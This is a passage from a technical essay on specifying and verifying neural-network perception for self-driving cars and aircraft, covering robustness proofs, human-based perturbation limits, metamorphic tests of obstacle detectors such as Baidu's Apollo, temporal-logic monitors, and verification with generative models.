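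Even the local property is NP-hard to check exactly, which means that no known method solves all cases quickly. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains, verifiers either use a lot of computation or work with approximate bounds. For example, if one node of a network computes $2a - b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every node gives a range for the score of each class. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network is robust at $x_0$. If the ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the ranges may include combinations of values that no image produces. The verifier can then split the perturbation set into smaller pieces and try again.

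*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 verification programs competed on such problems. One set of problems uses three networks that recognize German traffic signs. For each network, the set's designers picked three test photographs at random and five values of $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 15, presumably in brightness levels. A program has eight minutes for each of the resulting 45 properties.

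Even if a program proved all 45, the proofs would cover only images close to nine photographs. Of the three networks, the one most accurate on German signs classifies 96.5 per cent of them correctly, but only 81.5 per cent of Chinese signs from the same classes. Checking local robustness around three German photographs can't detect this drop.

The competition also includes a network with 138 million parameters, and the permitted changes to its input image range from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. Networks that locate objects are harder to verify than those that only name them, since they have many more outputs. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which deals with networks that assign a class to every pixel, reports that formal methods either don't scale to high-resolution images or give bounds too loose to be useful.

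Rounding errors cause trouble here as they did for ACAS Xu. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the perturbation set, so one program could correctly prove a property that another had refuted with an accepted counterexample. In 2026 the organizers required counterexamples to lie exactly inside the set, though Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases still depend on how a computer rounds.

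### What the distance leaves out and lets in

Many ordinary changes to an image fall outside the perturbation set. Rotating an image by one degree moves a point that is 100 pixels from the centre by about 1.7 pixels. If that point lies on the edge between a white sign and dark trees, the pixel there can go from nearly white to nearly black. This is a change of almost 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the limit of 15 brightness levels is about 0.06. The rotated image is therefore far outside the set, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

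A larger $\varepsilon$ doesn't solve this. A uniformly grey image is within 0.5 of every possible image. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the perturbation sets of a stop sign and a speed limit sign both contain it, so no network can label both signs correctly and be robust at both.

Even much smaller values can be too large, because the set then includes images that people would label differently. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it by at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel. The researchers then showed the results to 40 people. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, for 37 of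 the 100 pictures, at least 70 per cent of the people who saw the picture agreed on a new digit. When one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit, this happened for 88 per cent of them.

They then tried the pictures on a published network whose developers had proved that it labels 87 per cent of the test digits correctly under every change up to $\varepsilon = 0.4$. On the 100 automatically altered pictures, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63 per cent of the time. On the hand-made ones, its labels matched people's 12 per cent of the time, about as often as random guesses. The proof was correct, but its specification required the wrong answer for many of these images.

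Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance, meaning that a network's output stays the same when the picture changes in a way that matters. Training for robustness made it worse. On pictures where automatic alterations at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ had changed people's answers, an ordinary network's output matched the new answers 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a network designed to resist such alterations.

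Handwritten digits are an easy case because they are black and white, and only large changes turn one digit into another. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night may differ from the background by only 10 brightness levels. With $\varepsilon$ at 15 levels, the perturbation set includes an image in which the pedestrian is invisible, and local robustness requires the detector to report the pedestrian anyway.

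Other measures of distance have similar problems. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A pedestrian 300 metres away covers about 6 rows and 2 columns of pixels, or 36 brightness values in colour. If erasing the pedestrian changes each value by 0.3, the distance is $\sqrt{36 \times 0.3^2} = 1.8$. Changing all 3 million values of a 1,000 by 1,000 image by one level (1/255) gives a distance of 6.8. So a set large enough to include this invisible change also includes the removal of the pedestrian.

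Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building a perfect classifier is no harder than finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. With such a distance, a program could store one labelled image per class and correctly label every new image by finding the nearest stored one. This is another form of the circularity argument. It doesn't rule out a distance that works well enough near particular photographs. Images within a very small $\varepsilon$ of a photograph nearly always belong to its class, but such a small $\varepsilon$ excludes most of the changes that a camera on a car encounters.

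### Proofs about rotated images

A more promising approach is to describe the changes directly. A transformation $T$ takes a photograph $x_0$ and some parameters $\theta$, such as an angle, and produces an altered image. The perturbation set contains $T(x_0, \theta)$ for every $\theta$ in a stated range $\Theta$, and the requirement becomes

$$f(T(x_0, \theta)) = f(x_0) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

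Researchers call this a semantic perturbation set, because its parameters have an ordinary meaning. Anyone can understand and criticize "rotation by up to 10 degrees", which is much harder with "up to 0.03 per brightness value". The set also excludes most of the unwanted images. If the parameter is an angle, the set is a single curve through the space of images, and an image in which noise has turned a 3 into a 5 doesn't lie on it.

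The curve is difficult to work with because it has a complicated shape. To find the value of one pixel in the rotated image, a program rotates the pixel's position back by $\theta$. The resulting position usually lies between four pixels of the original, so the program takes a weighted average of the four. The pixel's value $p(\theta)$ therefore depends only on the angle, but it rises and falls irregularly as the position passes over light and dark areas.

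Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain how DeepG, a method that Balunović and co-authors published in 2019, handles this. It encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines,

$$a\theta + b \;\le\; p(\theta) \;\le\; a'\theta + b'.$$

To find the lower line, DeepG computes the pixel's value at some sample angles and fits a line as close below these values as possible. The line may still be too high between the samples, so DeepG calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change. Suppose the value is 0.02 above the line in the middle of an interval 0.1 degrees wide, and the gap can change by at most 0.5 per degree. At the ends of the interval, 0.05 degrees away, the gap may have shrunk by 0.025, so the value could be 0.005 below the line. Lowering the line by 0.005 makes it a valid bound throughout the interval.

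DeepG repeats this for the upper line and for every pixel. A verifier then works through the network as before, but the ranges now depend on $\theta$ and are much tighter. It usually divides the range of angles into small intervals and proves the property for each.

Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, replaced the slow steps in DeepG with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. On CIFAR-10, this cut the time per image from about 40 minutes to under 8 seconds, although part of the gain comes from the faster hardware. In these results, an image is certified if the network provably labels it correctly throughout the range.

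| Images and change | Correct without the change | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.4 |
| Digits, shift of up to 1 pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 7.6 |
| TinyImageNet, rotation up to 5° | 26% | 13% | 1.3 |

TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Its row comes from a network that other researchers had trained specifically to make such proofs easier. The problem is close to solved for digits, but not for colour photographs, even small ones with far fewer pixels than the images from a car's camera.

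Some of the uncertified images may still be safe, because the bounds can be too loose to prove a true property. For the same network and range of rotations, the method certifies 98 per cent of the digits with intervals of 1 degree but 86 per cent with intervals of 6 degrees. According to Cohen and colleagues, *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* reached 91 per cent at 6 degrees by using bounds made of several line segments. A certified rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of images for which the network is robust, and a low rate may only show that the verifier needs improving.

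Computing time grows quickly when changes are combined. Covering rotations of up to 10 degrees either way in intervals of 1 degree takes 20 pieces, and five parameters, each divided into 20 intervals, take $20^5$, or 3.2 million. Cohen and colleagues need about 0.1 seconds per piece in their fastest configuration for CIFAR-10, so five parameters would take about three and a half days per image.

Cohen and colleagues want to verify a network that finds the runway as an aircraft lands, but so far their method covers only classification. To find a runway, the network must also give the runway's correct position, which should change when the image rotates. The specification therefore has to state how the position must change with the rotation.

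### Weather and camera movement

Brightness and contrast are easy to add. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) includes them along with rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing. Weather needs more information than the photograph contains. The usual formula for haze gives each pixel the value

$$p(\beta) = J e^{-\beta d} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right),$$

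where $J$ is its value in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the haze, $d$ is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and $\beta$ is the density of the haze. At a density of 0.02 per metre, a pedestrian 30 metres away keeps 55 per cent of their contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 14 per cent. Each pixel's value changes smoothly with $\beta$, so a verifier can enclose it between lines as it does with rotation.

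But a photograph doesn't record the distances $d$. Someone has to measure them with lidar or estimate them, and any errors lead to errors in the perturbation set. The formula also assumes that the haze is equally dense everywhere and ignores the glare it causes around headlights. A proof would cover haze as the formula describes it, which may differ a lot from real fog at night.

If a camera moves a metre to the left, it may record part of the pavement that a parked van had hidden, and no transformation of the original photograph can reproduce that pavement. A specification that covers camera movement therefore needs a model of the whole scene, such as a generator that produces an image from a description of the scene.

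In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (2020), Wong and Kolter proposed another solution, learning the changes from examples. They train a network on pairs of images that show the same thing under different conditions, such as a room under different lighting. The network learns to alter an image according to a short list of numbers, $z$. The perturbation set contains every version produced with $z$ within a fixed distance of zero. This gives an exact set for changes that nobody can write as a formula. However, the numbers in $z$ have no ordinary meaning, so nobody can check the set by reading its definition. Whether it contains the lighting a real camera will encounter depends on the training pairs, and developers can only test this on other examples.

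### Human performance as the range

Each of these specifications needs a range, and the mathematics doesn't determine what it should be. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9, so the range for digits has to stop somewhere before that, but nothing in the method sets the limit at 30 degrees. Researchers often choose ranges that are neither trivial nor too hard for their verifiers, which is reasonable for comparing verifiers but has little to do with safety.

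Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, write each requirement as a transformation, a range for its parameters, and a statement of which outputs must stay the same and which must change with the transformation. For example, if the image shifts, the box around a pedestrian must shift with it, but its size and label must not change. Hu, Salay and colleagues suggest setting the parameter range by what people can tolerate.

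In one demonstration, researchers added random noise to a street photograph and used a formula for image quality to decide when people would begin to see the noise. The formula allowed a variance of up to 0.067. With a variance of only 0.001, the object detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light. It also found a car that it had missed in the original, which also violates the requirement because the answer changed.

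The limit of 0.067 is doubtful. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it often does in such calculations, this variance changes a typical pixel by about a quarter of the full range, which anybody would see. The formula was used in place of human judgment, but nobody had checked it with people.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, tested whether people could recognise cars in altered images. They started with 50 transformations from two software libraries and compared them with a checklist of hazards for computer vision. They dropped transformations that were irrelevant to safety or couldn't vary continuously, and kept one for each remaining hazard, which left eight. For each of these, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images. Five people, from about 2,000 recruited online, saw each image for a fifth of a second and decided whether it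 showed a car.

The same amount of brightening can ruin a bright image and improve a dark one, so Hu and colleagues measured the visible damage instead of the size of the transformation. Their scale runs from 0, for no visible loss, to 1, for the loss of all visual information. The permitted range ends where people become significantly less accurate than they are on the original images.

| Transformation | Limit for ordinary photographs | Limit for CIFAR-10 |
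|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | Not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | Not tested |

These limits are better founded than numbers chosen for convenience, but they still depend on choices. They differ between the two collections of images, so a developer can't use the limits for cars in photographs to specify a detector of distant pedestrians. Restricting viewing time to a fifth of a second makes the comparison with a network fairer, but drivers often look for longer, and with more time people would probably tolerate more damage to the image. The limit also depends on the number of answers collected. A small study can detect only a large drop in accuracy, so it would tend to set the limit at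 a higher level of damage and make the requirement stricter for the network.

The main requirement is that a network be at least as accurate on images altered within the limit as on the originals. An inaccurate network can meet this requirement, as in Hu and colleagues' example of one that recognizes a third of the originals and a third of the altered images. A second version requires only that the network's answers stay the same when the images are altered, so checking it needs no labels.

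Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks and report that none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. For some networks, failing is weak evidence of a real loss in accuracy. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell by 0.45 percentage points under noise, but the standard deviation of this figure was 0.61 points, so the data don't show whether there was a real loss. To pass with that much uncertainty, the network would have had to score about 1 point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which would put its accuracy above 100 per cent. The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-10, where one network's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed.

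A larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 kinds of image damage, using 16 classes instead of two. None of the 21 networks matched people's accuracy over the full range of damage, and the gap was largest for blur. Three networks did better than people on the images with the most noise, so human accuracy is not an upper limit on machine accuracy.

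Shen and colleagues also found that people cope equally well with several kinds of noise that affect networks differently. Developers therefore can't test a network on one kind and assume that it will handle the others because they look alike. Some of the gap between people and networks is easy to close. Retraining a standard network on about 12,000 damaged images raised its average accuracy under one type of blur from 47 to 65 per cent.

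Both studies check their requirements by sampling, and the requirements concern averages, so a network may fail on some images if it does well enough on the rest. A verifier would need a range for each image. The average limit is unsuitable for this because some images become unreadable long before others. The measure of visible damage also doesn't apply to rotation and other geometric changes, so human limits are missing for the changes on which Cohen and colleagues have made the most progress. A developer who wanted a proven range with a human justification would have to run new experiments.

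### From chosen photographs to other pedestrians

A proof of robustness covers perturbations of chosen photographs, but the detector will receive other images. Even the next frame from the same camera is usually outside every perturbation set, because the pedestrian has taken part of a step and no rotation or change in brightness can reproduce that movement. For ACAS Xu, by contrast, the theorem covers the inputs that the network will receive in flight.

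Developers can use sampling to estimate how often they could certify new images. If they draw 100 labelled photographs at random and certify 98 of them, they can be 95 per cent confident, by the same reasoning as the $3/n$ rule, that they could certify at least 94 per cent of all photographs from the same source. They learn more than they would from an ordinary test, because each success covers a whole range of rotations or haze. But the proofs don't reduce the number of photographs needed for a given confidence or make the sample more representative. They also can't settle a disputed label. If annotators disagree about whether a dark shape in a photograph is a person, they disagree about the required answer for every perturbed version of that photograph.

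SMIRK's developers could have proved that its detector tolerates noise, rotation and haze around every training image of the other three figures. The system could still have missed the construction worker more often than its limit allowed, because none of these changes turns a business suit into work clothes. Hu and colleagues identified this problem in 2020, when they left changes to a pedestrian's clothing for future work because they couldn't express them as a transformation. They also had no way to specify shadows that cover part of a person, although people can usually still see who is there.

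## Metamorphic tests of an obstacle detector

A proof of robustness starts from a labelled photograph, but test cars record far more data than anyone can label. Software testers had already faced this difficulty with other programs. They call a source of correct answers an oracle, and the lack of one for new inputs the oracle problem. For example, if a search engine returns 50,000 pages, nobody can check whether they are the right ones.

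Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by running the program more than once and comparing the outputs. Suppose a search for "pedestrian" returns 50,000 pages. A search for pages with both "pedestrian" and "bicycle" should return only pages among those 50,000. This rule is a metamorphic relation, which states how outputs must relate when the input changes in a known way. If the narrower search returns a page that the broader one missed, the tester can tell that the engine has made a mistake, even without knowing which pages each search should return. The requirement that a one-pixel shift must not change a detector's answer is also a metamorphic relation, of the simplest kind.

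### Lidar points that should not matter

Apollo is self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Two software-testing researchers examined the part that finds obstacles in lidar data. Each lidar frame is a cloud of points marking where the laser light bounced back. Apollo first uses a detailed map to discard the points outside the driving area (roads and junctions). A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and a further step draws a box around each one.

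The researchers derived their relation from the map step. Let $A$ be a frame and $A'$ the same frame with a few extra points scattered outside the driving area. If $O$ and $O'$ are the sets of obstacles that the software reports for each, then

$$O \subseteq O'.$$

The extra points could be dust, insects or sensor noise. An insect 100 metres away, well off the road, should not cause the detector to miss a pedestrian in front of the car.

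The researchers drew 1,000 frames at random from data that Baidu had recorded in real traffic. A frame normally had more than 100,000 points. They ran the software on each frame, added 10 points at random places outside the driving area, and ran it again. They did the same with 100 and 1,000 added points, which made 6,000 runs in all.

| Points added | Share of the original points | Frames that lost at least one obstacle |
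|---|---|---|
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 27 of 1,000 |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 121 of 1,000 |
| 1,000 | Under 1% | 335 of 1,000 |

In one frame, ten added points were enough to make a pedestrian vanish.

These figures may understate the problem because the researchers compared only the number of obstacles, so a frame passed if one obstacle disappeared and a spurious one appeared. But a violation doesn't show which of the two outputs was wrong, and some of the obstacles that vanished may have been false alarms. The researchers also left out Apollo's tracking step, which might retain an obstacle that the detector misses in a single frame. So 2.7 per cent doesn't measure how often a car running Apollo would miss an obstacle on the road.

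The relation is hard to dispute. If the map step discards everything outside the driving area, the network receives the same points in both runs and should produce the same output. A different output means that either the extra points influenced the result or the software produces different outputs from identical input, and both are faults. The researchers reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018, eight days before another company's car killed Herzberg. Baidu's team confirmed it and suggested retraining the network on data altered in similar ways.

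This test required no labeled frames or definition of an obstacle, because the map determines where the extra points may go. But it checks only whether irrelevant points interfere with detection, not whether Apollo recognizes people. It also doesn't cover somebody on the pavement who is about to step into the road, since the pavement is outside the driving area.

### Changed weather and pasted objects

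Relations for cameras usually alter the image much more. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) examined three neural networks that turn camera images into steering angles. The networks had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online school. Tian and colleagues changed the brightness and contrast of the images, shifted, rotated, stretched and blurred them, and added fog and rain with Photoshop filters. These changes can be combined in too many ways to try them all, so their program favoured combinations that activated parts of the network that earlier images had left inactive.

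The obvious relation is that the steering angle must stay the same. This is too strict, because a car can safely steer slightly differently, but a generous tolerance would let real errors through. As a compromise, Tian and colleagues required that

$$(\hat\theta - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda \cdot \text{MSE},$$

where $\theta_t$ is the network's angle for the altered image, $\hat\theta$ is the human label for the original image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and $\lambda$ is a number that the tester chooses. They found thousands of violations across the three networks.

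This version needs an oracle again, because it requires a human label for every image. Its tolerance also grows with the network's own error, so the test is looser for less accurate networks. At $\lambda = 1$, the network with the lowest error may be off by 5.6 degrees and the one with the highest by 7.9.

Tian and colleagues argue that the violations are real errors because the mean squared error was 0.41 on the altered images that broke the rule and only 0.035 on their originals. But they chose those altered images because the network's output was far from the human label, so the error was bound to be large. The comparison can't show whether the original label was still correct after the change.

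Some changes to an image probably should change the steering angle. An image shifted sideways looks like one from a car that has drifted within its lane, and that car should steer back. Tian and colleagues require the steering angle to stay about the same only when geometric changes are small, but deciding how small requires knowing how a good driver would respond. They used shifts of 10 to 100 pixels when measuring which parts of the networks different changes activate. *LiRTest* similarly applies weather and geometric changes to lidar data.

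*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) takes a more cautious approach with a program called MetaOD, which cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it into another without covering any object already there. Apart from the new object, the detector should report the same objects as before. The program chooses objects that suit the scene, such as a car for a street, and resizes each one to the average size of similar objects in the picture. The detector's output on the original photograph serves as the ground truth, and a box counts as unchanged if its intersection over union with the old box is above a threshold such as 0.5.

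Wang tested four commercial services, from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four freely available detectors. The eight systems violated the relation on 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13 per cent. In one street scene, pasting in a vehicle made the detector stop detecting a cyclist and several cars. In every failure that Wang checked by hand, the system had missed a real object or reported one that wasn't there. None of these failures involved a wrong class or a badly fitting box.

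The program looked for positions likely to cause failures, so the 13 per cent doesn't estimate how often these detectors fail in ordinary use. Some failures may also come from the pasting, which can leave unnatural edges. Wang recognized that such edges affect how a detector responds to the pasted object, and therefore didn't score the detector on that object. Retraining one detector on the images that had caused failures raised its average precision slightly, from 9.3 to 10.5 out of 100, which is still poor.

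### Rules about what happens next

In video, time itself changes the input, and people don't vanish or turn into bicycles from one frame to the next. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic for writing such expectations as formulas. One of their examples is that if the detector reports a pedestrian with a probability above 0.8, the probability must not fall below 0.7 during the next second. Leaving out one clause, the formula is

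$$\Box\,\forall i@x\,\Big(C(i)=\text{Ped} \wedge P(i)>0.8 \;\Rightarrow\; \Box\big(\tau-x\le 1 \Rightarrow \exists j\,(j=i \wedge C(j)=\text{Ped} \wedge P(j)>0.7)\big)\Big).$$

The box means "in this frame and every later one". The symbol $i$ stands for any object the detector reports, $x$ for the time of that report and $\tau$ for the current time. $C$ and $P$ give an object's class and probability. So whenever the detector reports a pedestrian with high confidence, every frame in the next second must contain the same object, still classed as a pedestrian with a probability above 0.7.

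This is a formal specification, and a program can check it exactly on any recording. It avoids the grounding problem because "Ped" means whatever the detector labels as a pedestrian, so the program doesn't have to interpret pixels. For the same reason, the program can't check whether the label is right.

The formula is also too strict, because even a perfect detector would violate it when a pedestrian walked out of the picture. The clause omitted above forbids the pedestrian's box from overlapping any other box during that second, so two friends walking side by side would violate it too. Hekmatnejad and colleagues present their formulas as examples of what the logic can express, and a developer would have to add exceptions before using them. Each exception, such as "unless the person has gone behind a van", again depends on what is actually in the scene.

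Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as the motivation for another rule over time, which requires an object to be assigned a class within a second of being detected and then to keep that class. Uber's software violated this rule repeatedly as it switched Herzberg between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so a monitor could have raised an alarm seconds before the impact, even without the correct class for her. But the software satisfied the rule about pedestrians detected with high confidence until the collision, because it never reported one.

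In a demonstration, Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran a detector on six frames from KITTI, a dataset of German street images, and checked its output against their formulas. The detector labelled one figure a cyclist in the second frame, a pedestrian in the third and a cyclist again in the fourth, which broke the rule that an object keeps its class. The output satisfied the rule about pedestrians detected with high confidence only because the detector gave no pedestrian in the six frames a probability above 0.8.

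Such rules can check human labels too. If a clearly visible object suddenly disappears far from the edge of the picture, something else must have moved in front of it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used a formula based on this idea to check KITTI's "largely occluded" labels and found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 video sequences. Checking one sequence of 390 images took less than 2 seconds. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues, 2024) describes a related tool that searches recordings for patterns of labels and boxes, much like a text search. It found more than 20,000 matches in 0.3 seconds.

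### Predicates that refer to the image

The embedding temporal logic of Kapoor and colleagues can express similar rules about time without relying on a detector's labels. Its predicates compare the current camera image with reference photographs, so their results can conflict with the detector's output when the detector misses something. But the monitor is then a second detector, which also makes errors.

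Kapoor and colleagues measured these errors with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the monitor rarely misses a condition and rarely reports it falsely. In a simulated navigation task, the monitor scored between 0.80 and 0.85 at recognizing when a robot had reached certain places. On three simulated tasks with robot arms, it averaged 0.82 but scored only 0.59 on the hardest, sorting blocks. On recordings of real robot arms, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a general model that answers questions about images. None of the tests involved pedestrians.

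Missing a condition is usually more dangerous than a false alarm, so Kapoor and colleagues also offer a more cautious way to set the distance threshold. Suppose a developer has 99 recorded runs and wants at most a 10 per cent chance of missing the condition in a new run. For each recorded run, the developer takes the frames in which the condition truly held and notes their largest distance from the reference photographs. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these 99 distances. If the new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its largest distance has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within the threshold.

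In the navigation task, this kind of threshold raised the share of true cases that the monitor caught from 83 to 93 per cent, but lowered the share of its reports that were correct from 87 to 79 per cent. These results are useful, but a monitor that misses 7 per cent of true cases can't by itself confirm that a detector's miss rate is far lower. Setting the threshold also requires ground truth, which simulators and annotators can supply, about when the condition held in the recorded runs.

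### The detector that reports nothing

Suppose a detector $D$ never reports anything, so that $D(x) = \emptyset$ for every input $x$. It satisfies Apollo's relation, because $\emptyset \subseteq \emptyset$. Its output stays empty when fog is added or a car is pasted into the picture, so it loses no detections. Rules about every reported pedestrian also hold, because $D$ reports none. The detector therefore passes every test that requires only that its reports stay the same or agree with one another.

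Any developer would notice a detector that reports nothing, but one that always misses the same people is much harder to notice. Suppose developers test a detector on 1,000 pedestrians, each with and without added fog. It misses 60 of them in both versions and another 30 only in the fog, so its miss rate in fog is 9 per cent. The relation exposes the 30, but without labels the developers have no way of knowing about the other 60.

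The empty detector fails only if a rule requires it to report something. One formula by Hekmatnejad and colleagues does this by requiring at least one frame with two objects of the same class. This requirement is fair only if someone knows that the video contains two such objects. For most of their other formulas, they assume that the detector always detects objects.

A tester can also require a detection by pasting a pedestrian into an empty street, after which the detector should report one more pedestrian than before. This would be a much stronger test than MetaOD's, but the tester would have to judge that the pasted figure still looked like a person in that place, at that size and in that light, which amounts to labelling the image.

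### Fog that hides the pedestrian

Even relations that only require consistency can depend on labels. "Adding fog must not change which pedestrians the detector reports" holds only while the fog leaves them visible. Fog with a density of 0.05 per metre, by the usual formula for haze, leaves a pedestrian 30 metres away with 22 per cent of their contrast, and one 100 metres away with 0.7 per cent. If the distant pedestrian differed from the background by 40 brightness levels, the fog reduces the difference to about a quarter of a level, which disappears when the image is rounded to whole levels. Any report of this person would then be a guess, but the relation counts a failure to report them as a fault.

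As with the one-pixel shift, a valid version needs an exemption, here for people hidden by the fog. Writing it requires labels, distance measurements, and a minimum contrast at which a person counts as visible. Experiments like Hu and colleagues' could provide that minimum. Testers can avoid this work by adding too little fog to hide anyone, but then the test is easy to pass and provides little evidence about driving in fog.

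Testers may also change something unintentionally. Researchers at a Fraunhofer centre in Maryland tested drone software in a simulator by checking that rotating the whole environment didn't affect how the drone flew and landed. In some orientations it had trouble landing. They had rotated every object but not the sun, so a shadow now fell across the landing pad. The intended relation was correct, but the scenes they compared didn't satisfy its conditions. The failure still exposed a real weakness, which they fixed by using a vision sensor that was less sensitive to light.

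A valid metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correct behaviour, so a violation proves that something is wrong. A computer can look for violations continuously without an annotator. The Apollo test found a serious fault from 3,000 pairs of runs. But passing shows only that the detector avoided particular kinds of inconsistency on the inputs the testers tried.

Developers can make relations more useful by combining them with a modest number of labels. If an annotator has marked a pedestrian in a photograph and the detector finds them, a valid relation extends that label to every altered version of the photograph. With ten suitable changes, 1,000 labelled photographs yield 10,000 further test images with known answers. The empty detector fails this test on the first photograph because it misses the labelled pedestrian. However, developers still need photographs of new pedestrians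 to estimate a miss rate, which neither the extra images nor proofs about altered photographs can replace.

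## An aircraft-taxiing network verified on generated images

Writing an exception to a metamorphic relation, such as one for people hidden by fog, requires knowing where the people are. A simulator has this information because it draws each image from a description of the scene. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore propose putting the simulator inside the specification. Let $s$ be a scene description, which lists the road layout, the weather and the position of every pedestrian, and let $g$ be the simulator, which turns $s$ into an image $g(s)$. With $f$ for the perception software and $S$ for the set of all scene descriptions, the requirement becomes

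$$\forall s \in S,\quad \Phi\big(s,\ f(g(s))\big).$$

This supplies both missing parts of their original formula. The inputs are all the images the simulator can generate, and the property $\Phi$ compares the software's output with $s$, which gives the pedestrians' locations. This avoids the circularity argument and makes exceptions easy to write. For example, a simulator can count how many pixels of each person are visible, so the property could require a detection only when that count exceeds some minimum.

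However, "pedestrian" now means whatever the simulator draws when $s$ includes one. A proof that used SMIRK's simulator could cover the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue, in every position, but no other people. A simulator or trained generator used in this way is called an input model. A proof about an input model applies to a real camera only under the coverage assumption that the camera's images of a scene are among, or close to, those the input model produces for that scene. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that the simulated images must be realistic and varied enough, but they have no formal test for either property.

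A verifier also needs $g$ in mathematical form. This is a serious difficulty for a realistic simulator, whose scene descriptions may contain millions of variables, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues left it for later work. Their experiment used the small black-and-white grids described earlier, where an obstacle (a white pixel) in the bottom half requires the answer "change direction". They proved that their networks never miss an obstacle on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels. The fastest solver took 0.04 seconds, 30 seconds and about 7 minutes respectively. Of the three other solvers, one completed the two smaller sizes within the one-hour limit and the others completed none.

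The largest network was trained on only 500 of the 19,650 images that Girard-Satabin and colleagues count as possible. Their total is exactly the number of 7 by 7 grids with at most three white pixels. The parts of the formula they print allow any combination of black and white pixels, or $2^{49}$ images (about 560 trillion), so the proof may cover far more images than they claim. But a network that always answered "change direction" would also never miss an obstacle. They describe a second check, for false alarms, but give no separate times for it.

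The experiment shows that a solver can prove a property of images the network has never seen. It doesn't test the main idea, because anyone can define an obstacle in these grids in terms of the pixels, without a simulator.

### Replacing the simulator with a network

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way around the need for a simulator in mathematical form. They trained a neural network to draw the images, since verifiers can already handle neural networks. (The first author is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the Reluplex work on ACAS Xu.)

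Their controller steers a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a small utility aircraft, as it taxies along a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, and the software shrinks it to a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. From these 128 brightness values, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, $p$, and its heading error, $\theta$, which is the angle between its direction and the runway's. The steering angle is then

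$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta,$$

where the hats mark the network's estimates, distances are in metres and angles in degrees. If the network correctly estimates that the aircraft is 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead, the wheel turns 3.7 degrees back towards the centre.

Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre line, and that it moves towards the centre. Neither property involves images or sets a required accuracy for the estimates. Like Seshia and colleagues, they specify the behaviour of the whole system, so a wrong estimate matters only if it contributes to violating one of these properties.

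They couldn't prove these properties by dividing the space of possible images into small regions and checking each one. Splitting the range of each of the 128 brightness values in two would produce $2^{128}$ regions, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. They would also have to specify which of the possible images look like a runway, which is the same problem as describing the set of street scenes.

The generator solves both problems. It takes the position $p$, the heading error $\theta$ and two numbers called latent variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and produces an 8-by-16-pixel image. The latent variables account for the differences between images taken at the same position and heading. For example, an image may show a painted dash of the centre line or the gap between two dashes, depending on how far along the runway the aircraft is.

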